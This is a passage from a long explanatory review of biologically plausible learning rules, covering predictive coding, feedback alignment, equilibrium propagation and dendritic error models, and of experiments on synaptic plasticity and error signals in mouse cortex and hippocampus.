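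Settling makes predictive coding slower than backpropagation. When Rosenbaum trained a small five-layer network to recognise handwritten digits, training took 31 seconds with ordinary predictive coding and 8 seconds with backpropagation. The weight changes in the early layers differed substantially from the true gradients, yet the network learned about as well, so exact agreement isn't necessary for learning. However, ordinary predictive coding failed to converge on a larger network.

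Whittington and Bogacz argue that the brain may be better off not matching backpropagation exactly. Backpropagation corresponds to assuming that almost all the noise enters at the output, but real data vary at many levels. Images of a letter, for example, vary in the length of the strokes and in the colour of individual pixels. A network with more even variances across its layers can also learn an association in both directions, such as from a letter to its sound and back, though with somewhat lower accuracy in each.

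The design raises two biological problems. Every value unit needs its own error unit, and Whittington and Bogacz know of no evidence for such pairs in the cortex. They suggest testing whether more diffuse connections would work. The second problem is that firing rates cannot directly represent negative errors. A neuron could fire at a moderate baseline rate for zero error and below it for negative errors, but pyramidal cells, the most common neurons in the cortex, typically fire too slowly for this.

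### Feedback weights that do not match

Like backpropagation, predictive coding needs backward connections that match the forward ones. In the chain, both must have strength w₂. Whittington and Bogacz (2019) note in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* that two-way connections are more common in the cortex than expected by chance, but many connected neurons are linked in only one direction. Even where two-way connections exist, some mechanism must keep their strengths matched.

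The learning rule itself could make the forward and backward weights match. In predictive coding, the change in w₂ is ε₂h, and both ε₂ and h are available at the forward and backward connections. If both connections use this formula, they change by the same amount, so weights that start equal stay equal. If both weights also decay by a small percentage at each step, any initial difference will shrink. With 1% decay, a gap of 0.8 would shrink to about 0.29 after 100 steps.

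The backward weights may not need to match the forward weights. In feedback alignment, they are random and never change. Suppose the chain starts with w₂ = −1 but the error returns through a fixed weight of +1. The rule then increases w₁, which makes the output worse. But it also increases w₂, faster as the middle activity grows, until w₂ becomes positive. The forward weight has then adapted to the feedback, which now has the right sign, and changes to both weights move the output towards the target. Whittington and Bogacz's review reports that networks with random feedback have classified well, though some concerns about the method remain.

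Feedback alignment still needs the error to arrive at the right time. In most computer versions, the forward and backward signals take turns, so each error lines up with its input. *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?* (Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio, 2025) simulates related networks in which activities and weights change continuously and at the same time. It shows that the useful part of each weight change is proportional to how long an input and its error overlap. If an input lasts 200 ms and its error arrives 50 ms late, three quarters of the useful change remains. If the error arrives 200 ms late, none remains, and the error overlaps with the next input instead.

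Learning with partial overlap worked in simulations, even without separate phases. But the tests used very small images and an artificial two-dimensional task. Layer-by-layer feedback also caused delays to build up in deeper networks, so those networks needed each input to last longer. This seems a more serious limit for an animal watching a fast-moving scene than for one looking at a still object.

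### Learning from two phases

A network can also do without error units if it represents the error as a difference between two states of the same units. In the prediction phase, the network receives only the input and settles. In the outcome phase, it also receives the correct output and settles again. Contrastive Hebbian learning then changes each weight by the outcome product minus the prediction product:

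Δw = η[(sending activity × receiving activity)outcome − (sending activity × receiving activity)prediction]

Connections must run in both directions for this to train the middle layers, since the correct output can affect a middle unit only by way of feedback. GeneRec, which the psychologist Randall O'Reilly published in 1996, derived the rule as an approximation to backpropagation. Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, uses a weak nudge instead of imposing the full answer. *Lock-in EP* (2026) explains that the method requires an energy function defined over components that influence each other in both directions. For a two-way chain, a suitable energy is:

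E = ½h² + ½y² − w₁xh − w₂hy

The activities move down the slope of E until they balance at h = w₁x + w₂y and y = w₂h. The output now helps drive the middle unit through w₂. With x = 1, w₁ = 0.75 and w₂ = 0.5, the network settles at h = 1 and y = 0.5. The prediction products are therefore 1 for w₁ and 0.5 for w₂.

Suppose the target is 1, so the outcome phase holds the output at 1. The middle activity rises to 1.25, and both products become 1.25. The weights then change by 0.25 and 0.75 times the learning rate. If w₂ were negative, raising the output would lower the middle activity, so the change in w₁ would have the opposite sign. The difference between the phases therefore gives the middle unit information that neither phase provides alone.

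In equilibrium propagation, the outcome phase adds β times the loss to the energy, where β is the strength of the nudge. *Dendritic Neural Networks with Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) gives the equations for both phases. After settling, the network divides the difference in products by β. The result approaches the true gradient as β becomes smaller:

| Outcome phase | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ |
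|---|---|---|
| Output held at the target | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Nudge with β = 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Nudge with β = 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| True gradient | 0.33 | 0.83 |

But with β = 0.01, the middle activity differs by only about 0.003 between the phases. Ordinary variation in a neuron's firing could easily hide a difference that small.

Both rules need matched weights, but they change the two directions of a connection equally, so the remedy from predictive coding applies here too. The harder problem is that a synapse must use Hebbian learning in one phase and reverse it in the other, so it needs a signal that indicates the current phase. Whittington and Bogacz suggest in their review that brain rhythms could provide this signal, if the input alone drove the output neurons in one part of each cycle and the target drove them in the other. They also describe a model in which the output moves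 gradually from prediction to target, so each synapse can learn from the rate at which the receiving unit's activity changes. The synapse then doesn't need two opposite rules, but it still needs a signal that a target is present, since activity also changes during ordinary prediction.

### Prediction and outcome through the thalamus

*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) proposes a circuit that would produce the two phases several times a second. The circuit runs through the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the visual areas and other parts of the cortex. A pulvinar neuron receives many inputs of ordinary strength from higher cortical areas. Together these inputs produce a prediction. The neuron also receives a few very strong inputs from neurons in a lower cortical area. These lower-area neurons fire in bursts every 100 to 200 ms and stay mostly silent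 in between. Each burst briefly overrides the prediction and copies the lower area's actual activity onto the pulvinar.

The pulvinar therefore alternates between a prediction and an outcome in a cycle of about 200 ms. It sends both back to the cortex, one after the other, without subtracting one from the other. Connections within the cortex then spread the effects to other layers, as in GeneRec. The outcome comes from the senses, so no one has to provide a label.

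O'Reilly also proposes how a synapse can identify the phase. Each synapse keeps two running averages of the same activity-driven signal, one fast and one slow, and changes in proportion to the fast average minus the slow one. At the end of a cycle, the fast average mostly reflects the outcome, while the slow one still contains much of the prediction. Activity that rises from prediction to outcome therefore strengthens the synapse, activity that falls weakens it, and steady activity, however strong, leaves it unchanged. O'Reilly cites an experiment on brain tissue that found this pattern. He identifies the two averages with two competing enzymes, CaMKII and DAPK1. The mechanism works only if CaMKII responds faster, which he presents as a condition rather than an established fact.

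He concludes that this is the only adequate current theory of how the cortex learns, a claim he calls deliberately provocative. He argues partly that the brain must approximate backpropagation because nothing else has been shown to produce powerful learning. This is a reasonable guide to where to look, but backpropagation's success on computers doesn't rule out a different method in the brain. The anatomy of the pulvinar gives more specific support, because it provides two inputs with the right strengths and timing. However, the mathematical link to backpropagation comes from idealised networks that settle in each phase, and a 200 ms cycle leaves little time for activity to settle across many areas.

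O'Reilly objects that predictive coding's error units require separate pathways for predictions, outcomes and errors, while connections in the cortex are heavily intermixed. In the standard version, only errors travel forward, yet neurons in higher areas clearly represent what an animal is seeing. Whittington and Bogacz, however, cite neurons that respond less to repeated stimuli and more to unlikely ones, as error units should. These responses are not decisive, because Rosenbaum found that large errors in a predictive coding network do not necessarily mark surprising features of the input. In the settled chain, for example, the middle unit's error is the output error times w₂, so it depends on the unit's influence on the output as well as on how wrong the output was.

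### Errors in the dendrites

A single neuron could carry both its activity and its error if it kept them in different parts of the cell. Pyramidal cells have basal dendrites near the cell body, which mainly receive signals from lower areas, and an apical dendrite, which receives feedback from higher areas. In *Dendritic cortical microcircuits approximate the backpropagation algorithm* (2018), Sacramento, Costa and colleagues built a model based on this division.

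The feedback from a higher area contains all of that area's activity, most of which is not an error. The model therefore adds interneurons, local inhibitory cells that learn to reproduce the higher area's activity. They inhibit the apical dendrite and cancel the feedback they can predict. Without a teaching signal, they cancel all of the feedback and the apical dendrite is silent. When a teaching signal changes the output, the feedback changes too, and the part that the interneurons do not cancel is the error.

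Some of this apical voltage reaches the cell body and alters the firing rate. A synapse on a basal dendrite then learns by a rule of the Urbanczik and Senn type. Its weight changes in proportion to the presynaptic activity times the gap between the actual firing rate and the rate predicted from the basal input.

In the original one-way chain, with w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, suppose a weak teaching signal moves the output a tenth of the way to its target, from 0.5 to 0.55. The interneuron cancels 0.5 of the feedback, so 0.05 remains in the middle unit's apical dendrite. If a tenth of that reaches the cell body, the middle activity rises from 0.5 to 0.505. If we ignore smaller knock-on effects, w₁ changes by 0.005 and w₂ by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. With learning rates 100 times higher for w₁ and 10 times higher for w₂, the changes become 0.5 and 0.25, the same as under backpropagation.

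Sacramento and colleagues show that this agreement holds in general as the feedback becomes very weak, if the backward weights match the forward ones. With fixed random backward weights, the model approximates feedback alignment instead. In a third version, the backward weights learn to reconstruct the lower layer's activity. All the synapses can learn continuously, without separate phases. But in deep networks, weak feedback leaves little error signal for the lower layers. In the example, the error shrinks by a factor of ten at each step down, and raising the learning rates to compensate would also amplify any noise.

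The model also pairs each interneuron with one pyramidal cell in the layer above, whose activity it learns to imitate. Sacramento and colleagues defend this pairing by citing experiments in which interneurons of the relevant type received input from higher areas. These results are evidence that the pathway exists, but not that it pairs cells one-to-one.

Neurons also take time to respond, and each layer adds to the delay. If every neuron averages its input over about 10 ms, a signal that passes through ten layers lags by about 100 ms, and the error needs as long again to return. Senn, Dold and colleagues, in *A neuronal least-action principle for real-time learning in cortical circuits*, try to remove this delay. In their theory, a neuron's firing rate depends on its voltage and on how fast the voltage is changing:

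r = ρ(u) + τ × rate of change of ρ(u)

Here u is the voltage, ρ converts voltage to firing rate, and τ is the averaging time. Suppose ρ(u) is 0.5 and rising by 0.02 per millisecond, and τ is 10 ms. The neuron fires at 0.5 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.7, roughly where ρ(u) will be 10 ms later. The next neuron averages this signal, which delays it by 10 ms. The delay cancels the first neuron's 10 ms lead, so the second neuron follows the first without a lag.

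The rest of the theory resembles predictive coding. Each neuron has an error equal to the difference between its voltage and what its basal input predicts, and the energy is half the sum of these squared errors plus a penalty for wrong outputs. The theory's name comes from physics, where an object's path makes a quantity called the action stationary, meaning that small changes to the path leave the action almost unchanged. Senn and colleagues define the action as the energy added up over time, and write it in terms of a weighted average of future voltages. Requiring the action to be stationary gives the equations for the neurons, including the look-ahead term. A learning rule at each synapse reduces the output error at every moment, so the input does not have to stay constant while the network settles.

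This is the most direct published reply to the objection that such networks learn too slowly for changing inputs. It has some experimental support, since pyramidal cells fire slightly ahead of a fluctuating input current. However, the cancellation is exact only if the look-ahead and the averaging use the same time constant, and a signal based on rates of change tends to amplify noise. Errors in the equations also travel back through the forward weights, so the framework still needs matched feedback. The editors of the journal *eLife* called the framework potentially important and its evidence solid, but asked for some details to be clarified.

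### A separate objective for each layer

CLAPP, the rule of Illing and colleagues, needs no error from the output because each layer has its own loss, based on predicting its own next activity. A score u measures how well the prediction and the later activity match. It is the sum, over all units in the layer, of each unit's later activity times the prediction that reached it. The loss is:

L = max(0, 1 − s·u)

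The label s is +1 if the eyes have stayed on the same object and −1 if they have just jumped to another. With a score of 0.4, the loss is 0.6 if the eyes stayed on the same object, and learning raises the score. If they jumped, the loss is 1.4 and learning lowers the score. Once the score passes 1 while the eyes stay on an object, or falls below −1 after a jump, the loss is zero and the weights stop changing.

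Gradient descent on this loss within one layer gives CLAPP's weight update, which is the product of a broadcast signal, an apical prediction and two activity terms. If the prediction is 0.5 and both activity terms are 1, the product is +0.5 during steady gaze and −0.5 after a jump. The gradient also assigns credit to the activity that produced the prediction, so a synapse has to keep a trace of activity from the moment before.

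Illing and colleagues developed CLAPP from contrastive predictive coding, which trains a whole network by backpropagation to distinguish the true next input from examples taken from elsewhere in the data. Greedy InfoMax, a later variant of contrastive predictive coding, divided the network into blocks and stopped errors from passing between them. The network still learned useful features, which suggested that layers could learn without guidance from the layers above. But even with one layer per block, Greedy InfoMax had to replay stored examples for comparison. CLAPP instead compares the activity just before and after an eye movement, so its ordinary input provides the examples to compare.

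CLAPP does not need matched feedback weights, separate phases or time to settle. It works even when the predictions come from the same layer and no signals arrive from above. The main non-local element is the broadcast signal, which must indicate both whether the eyes have jumped and whether the score has passed its limit. The second depends on every unit in the layer. Illing and colleagues suggest that neurons could mark a match between prediction and activity with a burst of spikes, and that an interneuron could add up the bursts. They describe this circuit as speculation and did not simulate it.

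They also assume that the apical input affects learning without changing the neuron's activity at the time. They base this on evidence that apical and basal inputs affect neurons differently. In Sacramento and colleagues' model, by contrast, the apical error has to change the neuron's firing rate before the basal synapses can learn from it. Experiments that measure how apical input affects both learning and activity in the same cell could therefore help distinguish the two theories.

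CLAPP avoids the credit assignment problem without solving it. In the two-weight chain, it would change w₁ the same way whether w₂ was 1 or −1, because the first layer's rule includes neither w₂ nor the target. CLAPP relies on the features that help predict the next moment also being useful for other purposes, which appears to hold for the images, speech and video that Illing and colleagues tested. Connecting those features to a particular task still requires another rule, such as the delta rule at the output. If an early layer has discarded a detail that the task depends on, it receives no signal that would correct this.

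## What have experiments on neurons shown?

Different theories of how many-layered networks learn require neurons to have different properties. O'Reilly's thalamic circuit needs synapses that respond to changes in activity but not to its level. Predictive coding needs neurons that signal errors, and Sacramento and colleagues' model needs error signals in the apical dendrites. Experimenters have looked for all of these, mostly in mice.

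### Synapses that respond to a change in activity

Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) tested the rule that O'Reilly's theory requires. Their paper, *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, is a June preprint, and O'Reilly is one of its authors. They used slices of hippocampus from mice 16 to 18 days old. The hippocampus is important for memory, but it lies outside the neocortex, the layered sheet that the theory is mainly about.

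One electrode stimulated the fibres leading to a neuron at 25 or 50 pulses per second. Another injected a weak or strong current into the neuron, so that activity was low or high on both sides of the synapse at once. The first half of each 200 ms presentation represented the prediction, and the second half represented the outcome. After ten presentations, the team measured the neuron's voltage response to a standard test pulse and compared it with the response before training.

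Contrastive Hebbian learning and plain Hebbian learning predict different results. If activity at both ends of the synapse is 1 when low and 2 when high, the product of the two activities is 1 in a low half and 4 in a high half. Plain Hebbian learning depends on the sum of the products from the two halves, while contrastive Hebbian learning depends on the second half's product minus the first half's.

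| Activity | Sum of products | Second product minus first | Response after 30–35 minutes (before training = 1) | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 5 | +3 | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| High, then low | 5 | −3 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| Low throughout | 2 | 0 | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| High throughout | 8 | 0 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

Rising activity strengthened the synapses, falling activity weakened them, and steady activity produced no reliable change. The result for steady high activity is the most informative because a Hebbian rule that gave more weight to recent activity could explain the opposite effects of rising and falling activity, but would predict the most strengthening when activity was high throughout.

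The averages distinguish rising activity more clearly from falling activity than from steady low activity. The ± figures are standard errors, which indicate how much an average might vary by chance. The averages for rising and falling activity differ by 0.69, nearly four times the standard error of that difference. Those for rising and steady low activity differ by only 0.30, about 1.4 times the standard error. The data are therefore compatible with a small amount of strengthening under steady activity.

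Jang and colleagues always changed the activity on both sides of the synapse together, so it is unclear whether changing one side would be enough. The receiving neurons also often fired less than intended, and the team suspects that the synapses responded mainly to voltage. They did not test their proposed explanation, in which one enzyme responds faster than another. More fundamentally, the electrodes imposed both halves of the cycle, so the slice made no predictions. The experiment shows how a synapse might use a difference between prediction and outcome if the rest of the brain supplied that difference.

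### Can a neuron predict its own activity?

Contrastive Hebbian learning requires the network to settle twice, first without the correct answer and then with it. Luczak, McNaughton and Kubo (2022), in *Neurons learn by predicting future activity*, suggest that a neuron could skip the first settling by estimating where it would have ended. Their rule is:

Δw = ηx(y − ŷ)

Here x is the sending neuron's activity, and y is the receiving neuron's activity once feedback has arrived. The receiving neuron's prediction of y, written ŷ, comes from the first moments of its response, and η is the step size. If x is 0.5, ŷ is 0.4, y is 0.6 and η is 0.1, the weight increases by 0.01. If the neuron always predicted zero, the rule would be Hebbian. If it always predicted its average activity, the rule would strengthen synapses when activity was above average and weaken them when it was below. The simulated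 networks performed worse with this last version.

In the simulations, a linear formula predicted each unit's final activity from its first 12 time steps. A network with 1,000 middle units misclassified 1.9% of handwritten digits, about the same share as a similar network trained by backpropagation.

Luczak and colleagues also derive a rule of the same form from a neuron's energy balance. Firing uses energy, but activity in the surrounding population increases the local blood supply. The weight change that most improves the energy balance is proportional to x times the difference between the population's activity, suitably scaled, and the neuron's own. Turning this into the learning rule requires treating the population's activity as feedback and the neuron's own activity as a prediction, which is a large step. Luczak and colleagues say that the accuracy of their simplified model of metabolism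 still needs checking.

The idea was tested on recordings from the auditory cortex of awake rats. The rats heard six one-second tones, each followed by a second of silence, for more than 20 minutes. For each neuron, a linear formula used activity 15 to 25 ms after a tone started or stopped to predict activity at 30 to 40 ms. The formula was fitted to 11 of the neuron's 12 average responses and tested on the remaining one. Across 55 neurons from four rats, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.36. A formula fitted to spontaneous activity between the tones also predicted activity, but less well, with a correlation of 0.2 across 40 neurons.

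This shows that a neuron's early response contains some information about its later response. In a second analysis, which bears more directly on learning, neurons that fired more than the formula predicted in the first half of the session tended to increase their firing in the second half, and those that fired less than predicted tended to decrease it. The correlation was 0.58, so the difference between actual and predicted firing accounted for about a third of the variation in how much neurons changed their firing. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many forms of synaptic change depend on, prevented these shifts.

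The direction of the changes fits the rule, and the drug result suggests that synapses changed. But the researchers calculated the predictions with a formula, and nobody has observed a neuron making one. Luczak and colleagues think that calcium inside the cell could carry the prediction, but acknowledge there is no direct evidence for this. The correlation also does not show that the prediction errors caused the changes, since some other property of a neuron could produce both a strong late response and a rising firing rate.

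### Slices that learn an interval

In *Ex vivo cortical circuits learn to predict and spontaneously replay temporal patterns*, Liu and Buonomano (2025) tested whether a piece of cortex could learn to predict without the rest of the brain. They kept slices of mouse cortex alive in culture for several weeks and made one sparse group of neurons sensitive to red light and another sensitive to blue. For 24 hours, the slices received a 440 ms train of red flashes and an 80 ms train of blue flashes every 20 seconds. The blue train started 10 ms after the red train did in some slices and 370 ms after in others.

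The researchers then presented the red flashes alone. The response peaked at a median of 203 ms in neurons from slices trained on the short interval and 648 ms in those trained on the long one. In the long-interval group, activity began to rise around the time the blue flashes would have started, but it peaked about 200 ms after they would have ended. The slices also replayed the pattern without any light. Their spontaneous bursts peaked after 54 ms in the short-interval group and 462 ms in the long-interval group.

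A local circuit can therefore learn roughly when to expect an event without feedback from higher areas. The experiment doesn't identify the learning rule. After training on the long interval, connections from the red-sensitive neurons to their unlabelled neighbours were stronger than connections in the other direction, though the comparison included only 12 connections. An ordinary Hebbian rule that favours the neuron that fires first might produce this imbalance, since the red-sensitive neurons were still firing when the blue flashes began. That rule alone seems less able to explain how the circuit learns a delay of several hundred milliseconds. Liu and Buonomano suggest that inhibitory synapses must have changed as well.

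### Do separate error neurons exist?

The same slices provide some of the evidence in a dispute about error neurons. Activity that appears when an expected stimulus is missing could be a prediction of the stimulus or a response to its absence. A response to absence should shrink when the stimulus arrives. Liu and Buonomano compared red flashes alone with red and blue flashes together in 28 neurons from slices trained on the long interval. Seven responded more to the red flashes alone, as neurons signalling an error should, and the other 21 responded about equally in both conditions.

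Such neurons could help predictive coding represent negative errors, with one group firing when an expected event fails to happen and another when an unexpected event happens. But the seven neurons did not differ from the rest in the electrical properties the researchers measured, so they may not be a distinct type. The blue flashes might also have triggered inhibition that cut short the late response, without any neuron computing an error for use in learning. The researchers argue that the response's long delay points to more complex changes within the circuit.

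Jang and colleagues reject the idea of separate error neurons. They repeat O'Reilly's objection that predictive coding needs separate pathways, and cite reviews that found no significant evidence of such pathways in the cortex. Many neurons respond less to expected stimuli than to unexpected ones, but Jang and colleagues attribute this to adaptation, the tendency of neurons to respond less after recent activity.

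Luczak and colleagues also avoid the need for error neurons by having each cell make its own prediction. Their single-neuron rule does not explain why cortical neurons fire more on average for novel stimuli than for familiar ones. They suggest that the sample may over-represent very active cells, or that circuits also make predictions.

Both sides can explain larger responses to surprising events, so these responses cannot settle the dispute. Researchers could run a stronger test by following the same neurons as many different kinds of expectation are violated. If a stable group signalled errors in every case, and silencing that group prevented learning without much affecting perception, the case for error neurons would be much stronger. Even then, other neurons might learn in a different way. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* lists several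 designs for keeping feedback apart from incoming signals. Only one group of these designs uses separate neurons, while others separate the signals in time or keep them in different parts of the same cell.

### Teaching signals in the dendrites

A teaching signal is hard to recognise during ordinary learning because researchers don't know which neurons should become more active and which less. Francioni, Tang and colleagues solved this by choosing each neuron's role themselves (*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, 2025). In the preprint, six mice learned to rotate a striped pattern on a screen using the activity of eight or ten neurons. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

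These were pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex. The researchers randomly assigned half to a positive group, whose activity turned the pattern towards a target angle, and half to a negative group, whose activity turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds received sugar water. The researchers set the target so that activity recorded before the task would have reached it in half the trials. Over two weeks the mice improved, mainly by reducing the activity of the negative group.

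The researchers used a fluorescent protein that responds to calcium to measure activity at two points on each neuron, one near the cell body and one far up the apical dendrite. The two signals usually rose together, so the researchers fitted a line relating them and studied how far the dendritic signal was above or below that line.

The signal in the dendrites was larger in the positive group when the pattern was turning towards the target, and larger in the negative group when it was turning away. This reversal appeared in all six mice, although the average gap between the groups was only about 0.15 standard deviations. Neurons with opposite roles lay side by side, so a single reward signal broadcast to all of them could not explain the opposite signals in their dendrites.

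Activity in the positive group turns the pattern towards the target, so a simpler explanation would be that each dendrite becomes more responsive whenever its own neuron is active. Francioni and colleagues checked this by looking only at neurons whose activity near the cell body was the same in both situations, and the difference remained.

To test whether learning depends on these signals, the researchers used light in another set of mice to activate inhibitory cells that act on the apical dendrites. The difference between the groups disappeared, and so did most of the learning. In the second week, these mice succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 80% for the others. But the inhibition also cut activity near the cell body by almost four fifths. The researchers adjusted the target to suit the lower activity, so the task did not start out harder, but less active neurons might still learn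 less for reasons unrelated to a teaching signal.

This is the best evidence so far that the cortex can send neurons the kind of individual feedback that credit assignment requires. It is only weak evidence for a rule based on sensory prediction, because the error in this task was the pattern's distance from a rewarded angle, whether or not the mouse expected the pattern to be there. An experimenter could test which error the feedback carries by unexpectedly turning the pattern towards the target, which would reduce the task error but increase the sensory prediction error.

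The dendritic signals also followed changes in the task error more closely than they followed the error itself, unlike the signals in standard backpropagation. Francioni and colleagues do not yet know whether the signals come from higher cortical areas, from chemicals such as dopamine or from the local circuit. They also do not know whether the signals change synapses or only affect the neurons' activity at that moment.

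In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata associated with action*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural task. Mice learned to lick a left or right spout depending on a sound. The researchers then moved both spouts to the right, so the left one partly blocked the old rightward lick. When the sound indicated the right spout, the share of trials in which a mouse aimed right but hit the left spout rose from 6% to 42%. In just over half of these trials the mouse tried again, aiming further to the right.

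The researchers recorded from layer 5 neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements. They imaged cell bodies on some days and tuft dendrites, the fine branches at the top of the apical dendrite, on others. Some tuft dendrites were especially active when a mouse missed and then corrected itself. These dendrites were much less active when the mouse missed and gave up, or when its first lick succeeded. The cell bodies responded most strongly to successful licks.

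A pure error signal should appear after every miss, whether or not the animal tries again. The signal that Scheib and colleagues found seems to combine the miss with the attempted correction. It peaked about 200 ms after the second lick made contact, so it probably did not start the correction, but it could have helped the animal learn from it. The researchers did not block the signal, measure synapses, or match dendrites to their cell bodies. The signal may therefore be a teaching signal or have another function related to correcting movements.

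### Errors or targets?

Feedback to a dendrite could signal how a neuron should change, or it could push the neuron directly towards a target activity. In the second case, called target learning, the synapses then learn to produce that activity with less feedback. For example, if a neuron's ordinary input drives it to an activity of 0.5 and feedback raises this to 0.75, its basal synapses strengthen until the input alone produces 0.75.

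de Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2025), in the conference abstract *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex*, claim that this describes the cortex better than backpropagation does. They built a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron in which calcium controls changes at each synapse, and checked it against recordings from layer 5 neurons in slices of mouse neocortex. They then derived predictions from both theories and compared them with existing recordings from the visual cortex of living mice. The population's activity matched target learning more closely.

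A related preprint, *Hierarchical Target Learning in the Mammalian Neocortex*, reports that input to the apical dendrite guided changes at basal synapses in slices of mouse prefrontal cortex. If this result holds up, it supports an assumption shared by several theories, including Sacramento and colleagues' approximation to backpropagation. The preprint's claim that target learning fits better than other theories is less certain, because the abstract gives no effect sizes and the comparison depends on how the researchers translated each theory into predictions about activity.

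The theories also differ less sharply than the abstract's title suggests. Predictive coding also changes activities before weights, yet its weight changes can come close to backpropagation's. Francioni and colleagues say their results could fit a form of target learning too. Knowing how far feedback moves a neuron's activity before its synapses change would help distinguish the theories.

### Learning from a single event

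Behavioural timescale plasticity is a form of learning that fits neither the Hebbian nor the predictive account well. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* describes how the neuroscientist Jeffrey Magee and colleagues discovered it. In 2014 they began recording from the hippocampus of rodents running on a circular track. Some hippocampal neurons, called place cells, fire when the animal is at a particular location. The team found that a neuron could become a place cell after a single plateau potential, a rise in dendritic voltage that lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds. When the researchers triggered a plateau themselves at a given location, the cell went on to fire there 99.5% of the time.

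The likely explanation is that an active synapse keeps a chemical eligibility trace for several seconds, and a plateau spreading through the dendrites strengthens the synapses that carry the trace. According to Quanta Magazine, a plateau can affect synapses that were active up to six to eight seconds before or after it. A mouse running at 20 cm per second covers 1.2 metres of track in six seconds, so a single plateau can link a neuron to a long stretch of the animal's path.

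This rule is still local because the change at a synapse depends only on that synapse's own trace and a voltage signal within its cell. It differs from the usual Hebbian learning because the two events can be seconds apart and the input does not have to help the neuron fire. Anant Jain, a neurophysiologist who studies the mechanism, is not convinced that it is non-Hebbian, partly because Hebb never specified a window of milliseconds.

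The rule also does not compare a prediction with an outcome. If an experimenter triggers a plateau when nothing unexpected has happened, the neuron still learns. In ordinary behaviour, plateaus depend on input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region whose signals can include cues that predict reward. Jang and colleagues describe this input as a special training signal. Surprise might therefore influence when a plateau occurs.

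Most of the evidence comes from the hippocampus, though not every cell there learns this way. Some also comes from the neocortex. Jang and colleagues propose that this kind of fast learning adjusts the brain's outputs to current needs, while slower error-driven learning builds the underlying representations.

### From synapses to the whole cortex

Jang and colleagues found their rule in area CA1 of the hippocampus, where Magee's team also found behavioural timescale plasticity. The changes Jang's team produced depended on differences within 200 ms, while those Magee's team produced linked events several seconds apart. The same kind of neuron can apparently learn in different ways depending on how it is stimulated. Measuring a rule in a slice therefore shows that a synapse can follow it, but not how much of an animal's learning depends on it.

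Jang and colleagues go further and call their results critical support for the idea that the neocortex learns by backpropagation. That conclusion would follow only if synapses in the adult neocortex obeyed the same rule, natural activity alternated between prediction and outcome at the right speed, and feedback moved each neuron's activity in the direction that reduces the network's error. Francioni and colleagues found neuron-specific signals that could help meet the last condition, but they used a reward task and did not measure synapses.

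A more direct test would track synapses in the neocortex of an awake animal while an experimenter changed what follows a familiar stimulus but kept the reward the same. The theory predicts that each synapse would change according to how activity on both sides of it differed between prediction and outcome, and that blocking those changes would stop the animal's predictions from improving. No experiment described here has combined these measurements, so the argument that the whole cortex uses backpropagation still depends heavily on simulated networks.

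## How well do cortical models built on these rules match the cortex?

If a simulation reproduces an experimental finding from the cortex, its learning rule and other assumptions are together enough to produce that finding, but the cortex may use a different rule that has the same result. For example, excitatory neurons in the cortex and hippocampus tend to respond more selectively than inhibitory ones. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* reports the same difference in a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits by ordinary backpropagation. The inhibitory units were about as selective when all their connections kept their random starting strengths. The pattern seems to come largely from the wiring, so it is little help in identifying the learning rule.

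A match is stronger evidence if rival rules don't also lead to it and nobody adjusted the model to produce it. It is stronger still if the model predicted the result before anyone had looked for it.

### Neurons that stop responding to long lines

The approach goes back largely to a model of the visual cortex that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999 to explain an effect called endstopping. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond strongly to a short line in their receptive field, the small region of the image that can drive them. Some of them respond much less, or not at all, when the line extends beyond that region. This is puzzling because the part of the line inside the receptive field has not changed.

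Rao and Ballard's model is a predictive coding network in which feedback from the higher level predicts activity at the lower one. The lower level has three groups of 32 units, and each group represents a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. The higher level has 128 units that cover all three patches. Rao and Ballard trained the network on several thousand patches from five photographs, updating the weights by the usual predictive coding rule with a small decay.

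A short line in a photograph is usually part of a longer one. The higher level covers a wider area, so it predicts the middle of a long line with little error but an isolated short line with a large error. If endstopped neurons are error units, this explains why they respond less to long lines. In Rao and Ballard's model, 28 of the 32 error units in the central patch lost more than half of their peak response as the line grew. Only five did when Rao and Ballard removed the feedback. The relation between response and line length also resembled a recording from a cat, although they had not fitted the model to it.

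Harrison, Stephan and colleagues (2007), in *Extra-classical receptive field effects measured in striate cortex with fMRI*, later tested a related prediction with brain imaging. They spaced moving elements so widely that no two could fall in the same receptive field in the primary visual cortex. That area responded less when the elements moved coherently, and so predictably, than when they did not. They intended the spacing to rule out interactions within the area and leave feedback as the explanation. The result supports predictive feedback but provides no evidence about how the feedback connections learned.

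Endstopping has several explanations. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* (Zhu and Rozell, 2013) reproduced a wide variety of these effects with a network that represents each image using as few active units as possible. In *Hierarchical Novelty-Familiarity Representation in the Visual System by Modular Predictive Coding*, endstopping comes from connections within a layer. Rao and Ballard pointed out that their equations can be rewritten so that inhibition within a layer replaces some of the feedback. *Sparse deep predictive coding captures contour integration capabilities* extended their model to about 1.3 million units and found endstopping again. The effect therefore also appears at a larger scale, but this doesn't make the rival explanations less likely.

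### Predicting the next moment without falling silent

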